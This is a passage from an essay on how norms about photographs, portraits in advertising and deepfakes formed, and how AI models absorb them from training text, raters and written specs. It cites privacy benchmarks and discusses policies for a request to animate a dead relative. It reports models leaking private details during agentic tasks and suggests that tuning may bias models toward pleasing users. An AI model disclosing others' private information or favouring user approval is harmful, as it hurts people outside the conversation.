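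Most complaints in the table also differ in kind from the panic over radio. Preston feared that a technology would harm its users, and research could in principle show whether that was true. Roberson objected that a company had used her portrait without her consent. Research on how the advertisement affected customers could not have settled that complaint, and it did not go away when a newer technology arrived.

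### Thierer and muddling through

Adam Thierer (2013), an American policy analyst who opposes most advance regulation of technology, sets out four ways to respond to a new risk. Prohibition bans the technology or some version of it. Anticipatory regulation limits its use before harm occurs. Resiliency prepares people through education, labels and tools. Adaptation means learning to live with the risk through trial and error and new social norms. Thierer thinks people usually manage with resiliency and adaptation, and that rules made out of fear do a lot of hidden harm because they prevent useful experiments.

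Thierer's example is Gmail. When Google launched it in 2004, privacy campaigners wanted to stop it from scanning messages to choose advertisements. Legislators did not act, and by mid-2012 about 425 million people were using the service. He concludes that people adjusted their expectations of privacy to accommodate it.

*Muddling Through* (2014), a Technology Liberation Front blog essay, applies the same idea to photography. It argues that attitudes to cameras in public changed quite quickly, and that etiquette developed to deal with people who misused them. It adds that the public does not adapt passively. People pushed back against Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, by calling the wearers "Glassholes", much as an earlier generation had mocked Kodak fiends.

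The snapshot row supports Thierer, since Americans never passed a general law against photographing strangers in public, and most now carry a camera. The advertising row does not, because people never got used to finding their faces on products, and the law that stopped this did not noticeably slow photography. Thierer allows for legal remedies where harm is serious, but he says that law can only slightly slow the need to adapt, and in this case it did much more.

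*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common view that rapid technological change requires equally rapid legislation. Fast legislation can go wrong, as California's 1899 law did, but New York passed its own law only a year after the Roberson ruling, and most of it is still in force. California's law covered far too much, a mistake that a slower legislature could also have made.

### Adapting or giving up

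Thierer's essay quotes a reply from the technology critic Michael Sacasas, who wrote that a change is not necessarily harmless just because people got used to it. Thierer agreed, and doubted that people would ever settle on a standard for judging such changes.

A stronger objection is that people who seem to have adapted may have given up. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They call this digital resignation, and argue that it is a rational response to surveillance and that companies' routine practices encourage it. If they are right, the number of Gmail users is weak evidence of approval. Some users had surely stopped worrying, but others may have thought that every alternative was as bad.

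By 1891, many young women at Asbury Park had stopped bathing because of the cameras. If the town's founder had not banned Kodaks, complaints might well have died down because the women who objected were staying away, and a historian might have concluded that people had accepted the cameras.

Resignation can also change the law. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) argue in *Privacy Nicks* that privacy law uses social norms to decide how serious an intrusion must be before it counts. The law ignores each small intrusion because it falls below that threshold. People get used to it and expect less privacy, so the next intrusion has to be larger to seem wrong, even if nobody agreed to the change.

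Waiting for norms to settle therefore affects how they form. American judges often delay rulings on new kinds of police surveillance until social norms become clear, and *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* argues that by doing so they give up power to shape those norms. It also warns that judges who treat a norm as settled may preserve old prejudices about race, sex or class. Judge Parker did something like this in 1902 when he suggested that other women would have taken the flour poster as a compliment. The public reaction suggests he misjudged the norm.

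*Digital whiplash* argues that digital technologies also weaken the mental abilities people need to recognise surveillance and respond to it, and that companies design these technologies to make people dependent. It proposes time to reflect on and debate whether digitalisation in its current form is leading to a desirable future. These worries are reasonable, but people who adjust to a technology have not always given up. One fairly good test is whether the people harmed by a practice also benefit from it. Holidaymakers who wander into other people's pictures usually take pictures themselves, so their tolerance seems fair. A schoolgirl whose classmate makes a fake nude of her gets no benefit, and if she stops complaining, it is probably because complaining did not work.

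### What seven cases cannot settle

Historians remember these seven cases largely because they produced laws, codes or famous lawsuits. Campaigners also wanted to stop Gmail's scanning, but few people now think of it as a turning point. A fair sample would include many techniques that annoyed people for a few years and left no rule behind, so the typical new technique might never get a settled norm. Even the fake nudes of 1888 seem important now mainly because deepfakes appeared in 2017.

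Whether the law seems to be speeding up depends on the starting dates. If we count from when each technique was invented, the first general law on faces in advertising took about 60 years, the photocopying ruling 35 and Virginia's deepfake law 2. But American libraries were already photographing pages for readers in 1908, 65 years before the photocopying ruling. And if the deepfake is a new version of the composite photograph, Virginia acted 131 years after the Brooklyn arrest.

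The column for wide acceptance matters most, but only two rows have a date in it, and one of those describes a single profession. Laws have exact dates, but those dates don't show when people accepted a norm. Germany has had a law on distributing other people's pictures since 1907, and many Germans who post such pictures online probably don't know about it.

The cases are not independent either. Three begin with the same camera and two with the same editing software, so the table covers only four technologies. Four of the cases are also mainly American.

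The last two rows are hard to compare with the others because the norms they cover are still forming. Eight states recognised a right of privacy in 1941, 53 years after the Kodak camera went on sale, and 23 more recognised it over the next 23 years. A careful scholar in 1941 could have concluded that the right would never spread much further.

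## Models trained on norms that predate the technology

A language model trained only on text written up to 1941 would have had no sign that the right of privacy was about to spread to most American states. Today's models are in a similar position on generated likenesses, because people keep arguing about them after developers stop collecting the main training text. A model's norms also come from people's judgements of good and bad answers, which developers use to tune it, and from the rules developers write for how it should behave. Any of these three sources can be old, but they have different dates and developers update them in different ways.

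### Training text

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text. A program hides the next word of a passage, the model gives a probability to each possible word, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. Nobody gives the model a list of norms, but it can predict that people will resent a stranger who publishes their letters, because so many people have written about resenting it.

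Most of this text is much older than the cut-off date. Lawyers have been commenting on the 1890 article on privacy for 136 years, and on the Grok pictures of January 2026 for less than a year. People keep writing about an event for years afterwards, so events in the last months before a cut-off get the least coverage. People also write little about a norm once everyone accepts it, so a model may learn more about past disputes over norms than about the norms people now follow.

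Developers can train a new model on newer text, which is slow and expensive, or continue training an existing one on that text. They can also let the model search the web. Searching helps when a user asks what Danish law says about deepfakes. It helps less when a user asks for a funny picture of a colleague, because the model will search only if it first treats the request as questionable.

### Human judgements

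After this first stage, a model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Developers therefore show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. A second model learns to give each reply a score that predicts these choices. If the scores are *a* and *b*, it predicts that people will choose the first reply with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Developers then train the main model to produce replies with high scores.

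Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a reply that helps to animate a photograph of a dead relative and 40 percent prefer a polite refusal. The two replies' scores will differ by about 0.4. Since training favours the higher score, the finished model may help nearly every time rather than six times in ten. Developers usually limit how far the model can move from its earlier state, but the minority's view is still underrepresented.

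The raters' choices reflect what they thought at the time. Someone judging replies in 2021 might have seen nothing wrong with a request to change the clothes in a stranger's photograph, since few people had come across a tool that could do it convincingly. A developer can update this source by collecting new comparisons on the disputed subject and tuning the model again. That takes much less work than retraining the model on new text, but somebody first has to notice that the old comparisons have become misleading.

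### Written rules

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model, Claude. Staff write each document, use it to produce or grade examples of good behaviour, and train the next version of the model on those examples. Anthropic says its constitution has to work both as a statement of ideals and as training material.

Developers can give a model some new rules without retraining it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules are fixed for every user, but OpenAI can also send "system" instructions in a message to the model, and neither the user nor the company that built the app can override those. A new rule sent this way, or a filter outside the model, could take effect the day it is written.

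Written rules are the easiest of the three sources to change, but a model does not automatically follow them. OpenAI conceded in both the 2025 and 2026 versions of its rules that its models did not yet fully reflect them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules, using one model to write test requests and others to judge the replies. Compliance differed by up to 20 percent between developers. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave a user unrealistic guarantees, although OpenAI's rules call for rational optimism. Using models as judges makes such tests cheap, but a judge trained on largely the same material may miss the same problems as the model it is judging.

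A model can therefore reflect norms from several periods. It may be able to describe the TAKE IT DOWN Act accurately because its training text includes news from 2025, yet treat a borderline picture as harmless because its raters did.

### What tests of privacy judgement have found

Most tests of whether models respect privacy start from Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. ConfAIde, which Mireshghallah and colleagues published in 2024, has four levels of difficulty. At the first, the model rates how sensitive a kind of information is, and at the second it judges whether particular uses of it are acceptable. At the third, it decides whether to pass on one person's secret to another. At the fourth, it writes a meeting summary or task list for a group that includes someone who should not learn a certain detail. In situations where people would have withheld private information, GPT-4 revealed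 it 39 percent of the time and ChatGPT 57 percent.

PrivacyLens, also from 2024, tested what models do as well as how they answer questions about privacy. Shao and colleagues wrote 493 short descriptions of information flows, each specifying Nissenbaum's five items. They turned each description into a story, and then into a simulated task, such as answering an email with access to someone's files. Models often answered correctly when asked whether a disclosure was acceptable, but still made unacceptable disclosures while doing the task. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked information in about 26 percent of cases and Meta's Llama 3 70B in about 39 percent.

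Small changes in the wording of a question can also change a model's answer, so it is risky to say that a model "has" a certain norm. LLM-CI, a tool by Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, rewords each question in several ways and counts only the consistent answers.

Later tests are closer to how people now use models. *CIMemories* (2025) gave models long, invented user profiles, like those a chatbot with a memory collects, and then set tasks that called for sharing only some of the details. The worst models disclosed up to 69 percent of the details they should have withheld. *IDP-Bench* (2026) covers information involving several people, where one person can reveal another's secret. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer across several applications.

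*Privacy Conductor* (2026) reports that neither larger models nor deeper reasoning solved the problem in tests on company documents, though training models to reason about contextual integrity did reduce leaks. Further training can also do accidental harm. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models on harmless material, using one pass through the data and default settings, then tested them on all the PrivacyLens scenarios and 100 from CIMemories. They found that the fine-tuning could break the models' ability to judge what to keep private. A company that tunes a model to sound friendlier might therefore undo a norm the model had learned properly.

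When norms are outdated, the problem with all these tests is the answers they count as correct. PrivacyLens took its norms from American laws on health and financial records, from public surveys and from earlier research. PrivaCI-Bench, another test, takes its correct answers from court decisions. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) objects that such tests treat norms as fixed, whereas Nissenbaum's theory is meant to follow them as technology and society change. It adds that laws do not always match the norms people live by, and that a survey of individual preferences can miss what a community would agree on.

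A model with norms from 2020 would get full marks on a test whose answers date from 2020. To detect old norms, a test needs questions whose right answer changed on a known date. The history of photocopying and photography could supply many of these. For example, using a stranger's portrait in an advertisement without asking was lawful in New York in January 1903 but unlawful by the end of that year.

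### Models that stopped reading in 1913

Some researchers have built models from old text alone, mostly to study the past. The largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English published before 1930, including newspapers and case law, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Its builders didn't transcribe the scans with the newest text-recognition software because it can insert modern facts into old pages.

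*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of these models by how well they predict text from before and after their cut-off dates. The measure is the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, and fewer is better. The table's last column adds a dispute over pictures from the years before each cut-off.

| Model | Cut-off | Extra bits needed for later text | Recent dispute at that date |
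|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 19% | Mumler's spirit photographs |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 35% | Bismarck's deathbed photograph |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 40% | California's portrait law |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 30% | New York's law on faces in advertising |
| Talkie | 1930 | 41% | The *Evening Graphic*'s composites |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 42% | Sexual deepfakes |

For all six models, including the modern one, future text was harder to predict than past text. But the figures don't measure norms. Later text has new words, new subjects and sometimes cleaner scans, and any of these could account for part of the gap.

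A researcher could easily ask TypewriterLM whether a flour company may print a girl's portrait, and then whether a man may pay for a moving picture of his dead father speaking. Comparing its answers with a recent model's would show how far each model extends the norms it has learned. Nobody seems to have run such a test. None of the tests of privacy judgement covers whether generating a likeness of a real person is acceptable. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) comes closest because it uses pictures, but it tests whether an agent should pass on the information in a picture, not whether it should make one.

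Research on imitating old text suggests that tuning may not fully replace a model's norms. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tried to make modern models write like people of an earlier period. Tuned models fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell their prose from real period writing, and the paper tentatively concludes that only training on period text might work. *Time Machine Experiments* similarly warns that telling a modern model to behave as if its knowledge stopped earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later. If the first stage of training has such lasting effects on style and knowledge, it may have them on norms too. A model tuned to new rules about likeness might follow them for familiar requests and fall back on older assumptions for unusual ones. This is only an inference, since the experiments tried to make models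 imitate the past, not adopt newer norms.

### Developers' rules on real people

Company rules about depicting real people are clearest on sexual content and deception. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies* (2026), a third-party record of the terms in force in May, lists bans on false portrayals that could amount to defamation and on realistic sexual depictions without consent. Google's generative AI policy, as revised in December 2024, forbade impersonating anyone "living or dead" without disclosure if the aim was to deceive. Since the Grok scandal, X has banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

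The Model Spec of 29 October 2026 covers information more fully than pictures. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that it now explicitly calls for "contextual integrity". Its example is a woman who once told the model that she was pregnant. If she later asks for a draft message to her colleagues, the draft must not reveal her pregnancy. The Spec also adds a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That default is sensible for an office email, but it gives a model little guidance where people have not yet settled on a norm.

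In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that limits that judgement. OpenAI thinks a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated. But it also warns against a model that works out for itself what a person "really" wants or which future society ought to pick, because such a model replaces people's judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to point out overlooked consequences, help the user to reflect, and leave the decision to the user.

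This works well when the user is the person who might regret the result, as with an angry email. But a colleague shown in a generated picture has no part in the conversation, so helping the user reflect protects her only if the user's conscience leads them to hold back. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach the model little about hard cases. The pregnancy example supports the complaint, since few people would think that draft acceptable.

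Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on judgement from the start. Anthropic accepts that people can see rules in advance and spot breaches easily, and that users will find it harder to talk a model out of following rules. But rules often don't account for a situation, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. An earlier constitution listed separate principles, while the current one explains why Anthropic wants certain behaviour, in the hope that Claude will apply the reasons to new cases.

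A model that has learned why consent matters is better prepared for an unforeseen kind of picture than one that has learned a list of forbidden pictures. But when the written reasons don't settle a case, the model relies on judgement learned from its training text and its raters, whose norms may be older than the constitution. Outdated judgement is harder to find than an outdated written rule because it shows up only when someone tests the model on the right case.

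### A dead grandfather speaks at a party

Lee Geon Hui, a South Korean, wanted to thank his father, who had raised him alone. He wrote a message and hired a company called Vaice to make a short video of his late grandfather delivering it. The figure in the video called Lee's father "my most precious son" and apologised for making him do farm work as a child and for opposing his decision to become a hairstylist (Arab News, *Grieving South Koreans seek comfort in AI videos of deceased loved ones*, 2026).

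Lee is not unusual. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes startups that build simulations of the dead from their emails, photographs and voice recordings. Suppose a man asks an AI model for a video of his grandfather, who died four years ago, speaking to the whole family at a New Year party. He supplies photographs, a voicemail and a script.

New York's 1903 law doesn't help, because it protected only living people, and only against uses in advertising and trade. It wouldn't apply even to a studio that charged for the video.

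Germany's law of 1907 does apply, since the grandfather died less than ten years ago and an artificial video of a recognisable man is a likeness. The law restricts distribution and public display, so the grandson could make the video without anyone's consent, and showing it at a party at home probably isn't public display. To send the file to his cousins, he needs the consent of his grandfather's widow and children, including an uncle who hates the idea, and he has no say himself. The consent requirement ends in six years. It covers the grandfather's face, but not his voice or the words in the script.

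The press photographers' 1991 statement binds only members of their association and concerns pictures that deceive the public. No one at the party, except perhaps a small child, will think the grandfather is alive. A newspaper that printed a frame from the video as an old family photograph would clearly break the rule. The rule would also be useful at the party if applied by analogy, because guests may know that the picture is artificial and still believe that the words came from a letter or a diary.

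Current law is mostly no clearer. New York's December 2025 law on digital replicas of dead people protects performers from commercial use. California also restricts commercial use, for 70 years after death, but only for people whose identity had commercial value when they died or because of their death. European data protection law generally doesn't cover the dead. The EU's AI Act exempts personal use and defines a deepfake as resembling "existing persons", so it is debatable whether the definition includes the dead.

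| Rule | Played at the party | Posted online by the grandson | Used in a studio's advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1903 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, because he is dead |
| Germany, 1907 | Probably allowed, but sending copies needs the family's consent | Needs the family's consent | Needs the family's consent |
| Press photographers, 1991 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
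| California, now | Not covered | Not covered | Needs the heirs' consent if his likeness had commercial value |
| Danish bill | Probably allowed | Needs consent for 50 years after death | Needs consent for 50 years after death |
| EU AI Act, now | No label needed | No label needed | Label probably needed |

The rules differ most on the video posted online, which an uncle could stop in Germany but not in California. They hardly conflict on the party itself, because almost none of them applies there. Bariach and colleagues argue that most harms from generated likenesses arise only when someone distributes them, because the person who made the picture knows it is artificial. This is a reason to treat private uses leniently.

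That is less true of this video than of most. Lee's father would have known that Lee had made the apology, but it could still have changed how he remembered his own father. None of the rules covers the script, the part most likely to matter to the family, or requires anyone to consider what the grandfather would have wanted.

An American case shows how much influence a script can have. Christopher Pelkey's family made an AI video of him for the sentencing of his killer. A court has since criticised the video for carrying "undue emotional weight", according to *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026). Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, who made it, maintained that "Chris' sentiment does not change". She may well have known her brother's mind, but nobody else in the courtroom could check. Wales also took part in a Harvard discussion of such simulations, where scholars were still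 working out the legal and moral questions, according to *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026).

### Four ways to answer him

The grandson is waiting for a reply, and the developer of the model needs a general policy for requests like his.

One policy is to extend old principles by analogy, as judges have done for centuries. The training text contains many examples. Justice Cobb's rule from Georgia, that a person can waive privacy for one purpose and keep it for another, fits the case quite well. The grandfather let his family photograph him for their own use, and they are keeping the video among themselves.

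But the answer depends on which analogy the model uses. The video resembles a portrait on the mantelpiece, which nobody would forbid, but it also resembles a forged letter, or a sketch in which a cousin wears the old man's hat and imitates his voice. A similar choice of comparisons divided the Court of Claims over photocopying. A model tuned to please its user may tend to choose a comparison that supports granting the request. A developer could reduce this risk by training it to consider the least favorable comparison as well.

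A more cautious developer might have the model refuse until norms settle, since the dead can't object and a refusal is easy to reverse, unlike a video that upsets a widow. But the wait could be long. In most of the older cases a law took 15 years or more, and the norms often took longer. If every careful company refused, that would also distort the norms, because people work out what is acceptable partly by trying things and seeing how others react. Anyone can still run a downloaded model, so the only videos for people to react to would come from those who cared least about the rules. Refusal is right for sexual pictures of people who have not consented, but the public has largely made up its mind about those.

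Elected legislators made current law or could change it, whereas nobody elected the staff who write a company's rules. Users can also look up the law. But in the summer of 1902, New York law allowed the flour company to print Roberson's face, so a model that followed it would have helped design the poster. California's 1899 law was too strict and covered even ordinary news pictures. A model must also decide whose law to follow when the cousins live in Hamburg and Los Angeles, and it may have learned the law as it stood two years ago. Current law works better as a minimum than as a complete policy.

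The fourth policy is to ask what the person depicted would expect. Roberson, the bather at Cranz and the women in the Grok pictures all complained that someone had used them in a way they had never agreed to, and this policy addresses that complaint. It also suits people who are not famous, whom the right of publicity mostly does not protect.

This policy has a serious flaw when the person is powerful. No candidate expects to appear in an opponent's satire, and a model that deferred to candidates' expectations would let them block jokes about themselves. Judge Parker expected photographers to leave him alone while he ran for president. For public figures, a developer needs a rule about free speech and deception instead.

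Most people who died before 2022 never thought about whether they would want to appear in an AI-generated video, so someone has to guess, usually the person who wants the video. OpenAI's warning about models that privately decide what someone "really" wants also applies to people who have died and can't be asked.

The model can at least ask the grandson whether his grandfather liked being filmed, whether his grandmother has agreed, and whether the old man ever said anything like the apology in the script. If the answers are doubtful, some versions of the video need less guessing, such as one that uses only words from the grandfather's letters, or one that opens with the grandson explaining that he wrote the speech.

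For private people, this last policy seems the best starting point, with current law as the minimum. It stays up to date because the family gives its current view, whereas an analogy or a statute dates from when it was made. Asking takes the user a minute, and a dishonest user can lie, but a dishonest user could also evade every other policy except a flat refusal.

### Freezing norms or setting them

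A Kodak owner in 1890 who asked friends, a newspaper columnist and a clergyman whether it was rude to photograph bathers would have heard different answers. People who ask a widely used AI model today all get much the same answer. This could keep a norm in place after people would otherwise have changed their minds, or establish one before they have decided what they think.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) describes how the first of these could happen. It defines lock-in as when a whole population becomes confident of something false because of a feedback loop. People write down what they believe, developers train a model on that writing, and the model repeats the beliefs to people, who take them as fresh evidence. In the paper's mathematical model, lock-in requires both this loop and too much trust in the AI.

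Trust in a model matters because it makes people more confident when the model agrees with them. Suppose a woman is 60 percent sure of something and believes the model is right four times out of five. If the model agrees with her, she should be about 86 percent sure, since (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86. But if the model is only repeating what people like her wrote, she has learned almost nothing. Her added confidence then affects what she writes, and the next model learns from that.

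The researchers also simulated the loop and found that opinions became less varied well before the population locked in. They then looked for the same early sign in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that the variety of concepts fell when new versions of the models came out. They reasonably call this partial support, since users may have changed what they used the chatbots for when a better version arrived, and a narrower range of topics does not show that a norm about pictures has become fixed.

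The theory also concerns beliefs that stay false no matter how many people hold them, whereas norms depend on what people expect of one another. A model can therefore create a norm by describing it as if it already existed. If a model tells millions of users that people normally ask a family before animating a dead relative, some of them will start to ask because they think everyone does, and the statement may become true.

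In 1902, lawyers who consulted the existing law books agreed with Parker that there was no precedent for the right Roberson claimed. If newspapers had asked a model trained on those books, the answer might have been that the ruling was correct and her complaint unusual. That could have hurt her cause, because New York passed its law in response to anger among editors and readers, despite the lack of precedent.

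There may be less uniformity now, because several companies make popular models and give them different rules. OpenAI has also revised its Model Spec repeatedly since the first version in 2024, far more often than most legislatures revise a statute. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that models should not decide for themselves what is good for society. But a model can't avoid influencing norms altogether, because whether it gives the grandson a video, a question or a refusal, he learns something about what people find normal.

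Models could also be a better source than gossip on what other people think. The landlords who misjudged one another's views on unmarried couples could have learned the truth from a model. A teenager who thinks his friends find fake nudes funny could learn from one that most people in the British survey of 2025 objected to them. No such survey covers the grandson's video, so the model should say that families disagree and that nobody has counted how many hold each view. When a survey exists, the model should give its date, because a norm can change a lot in ten years and the training text will not show the change.
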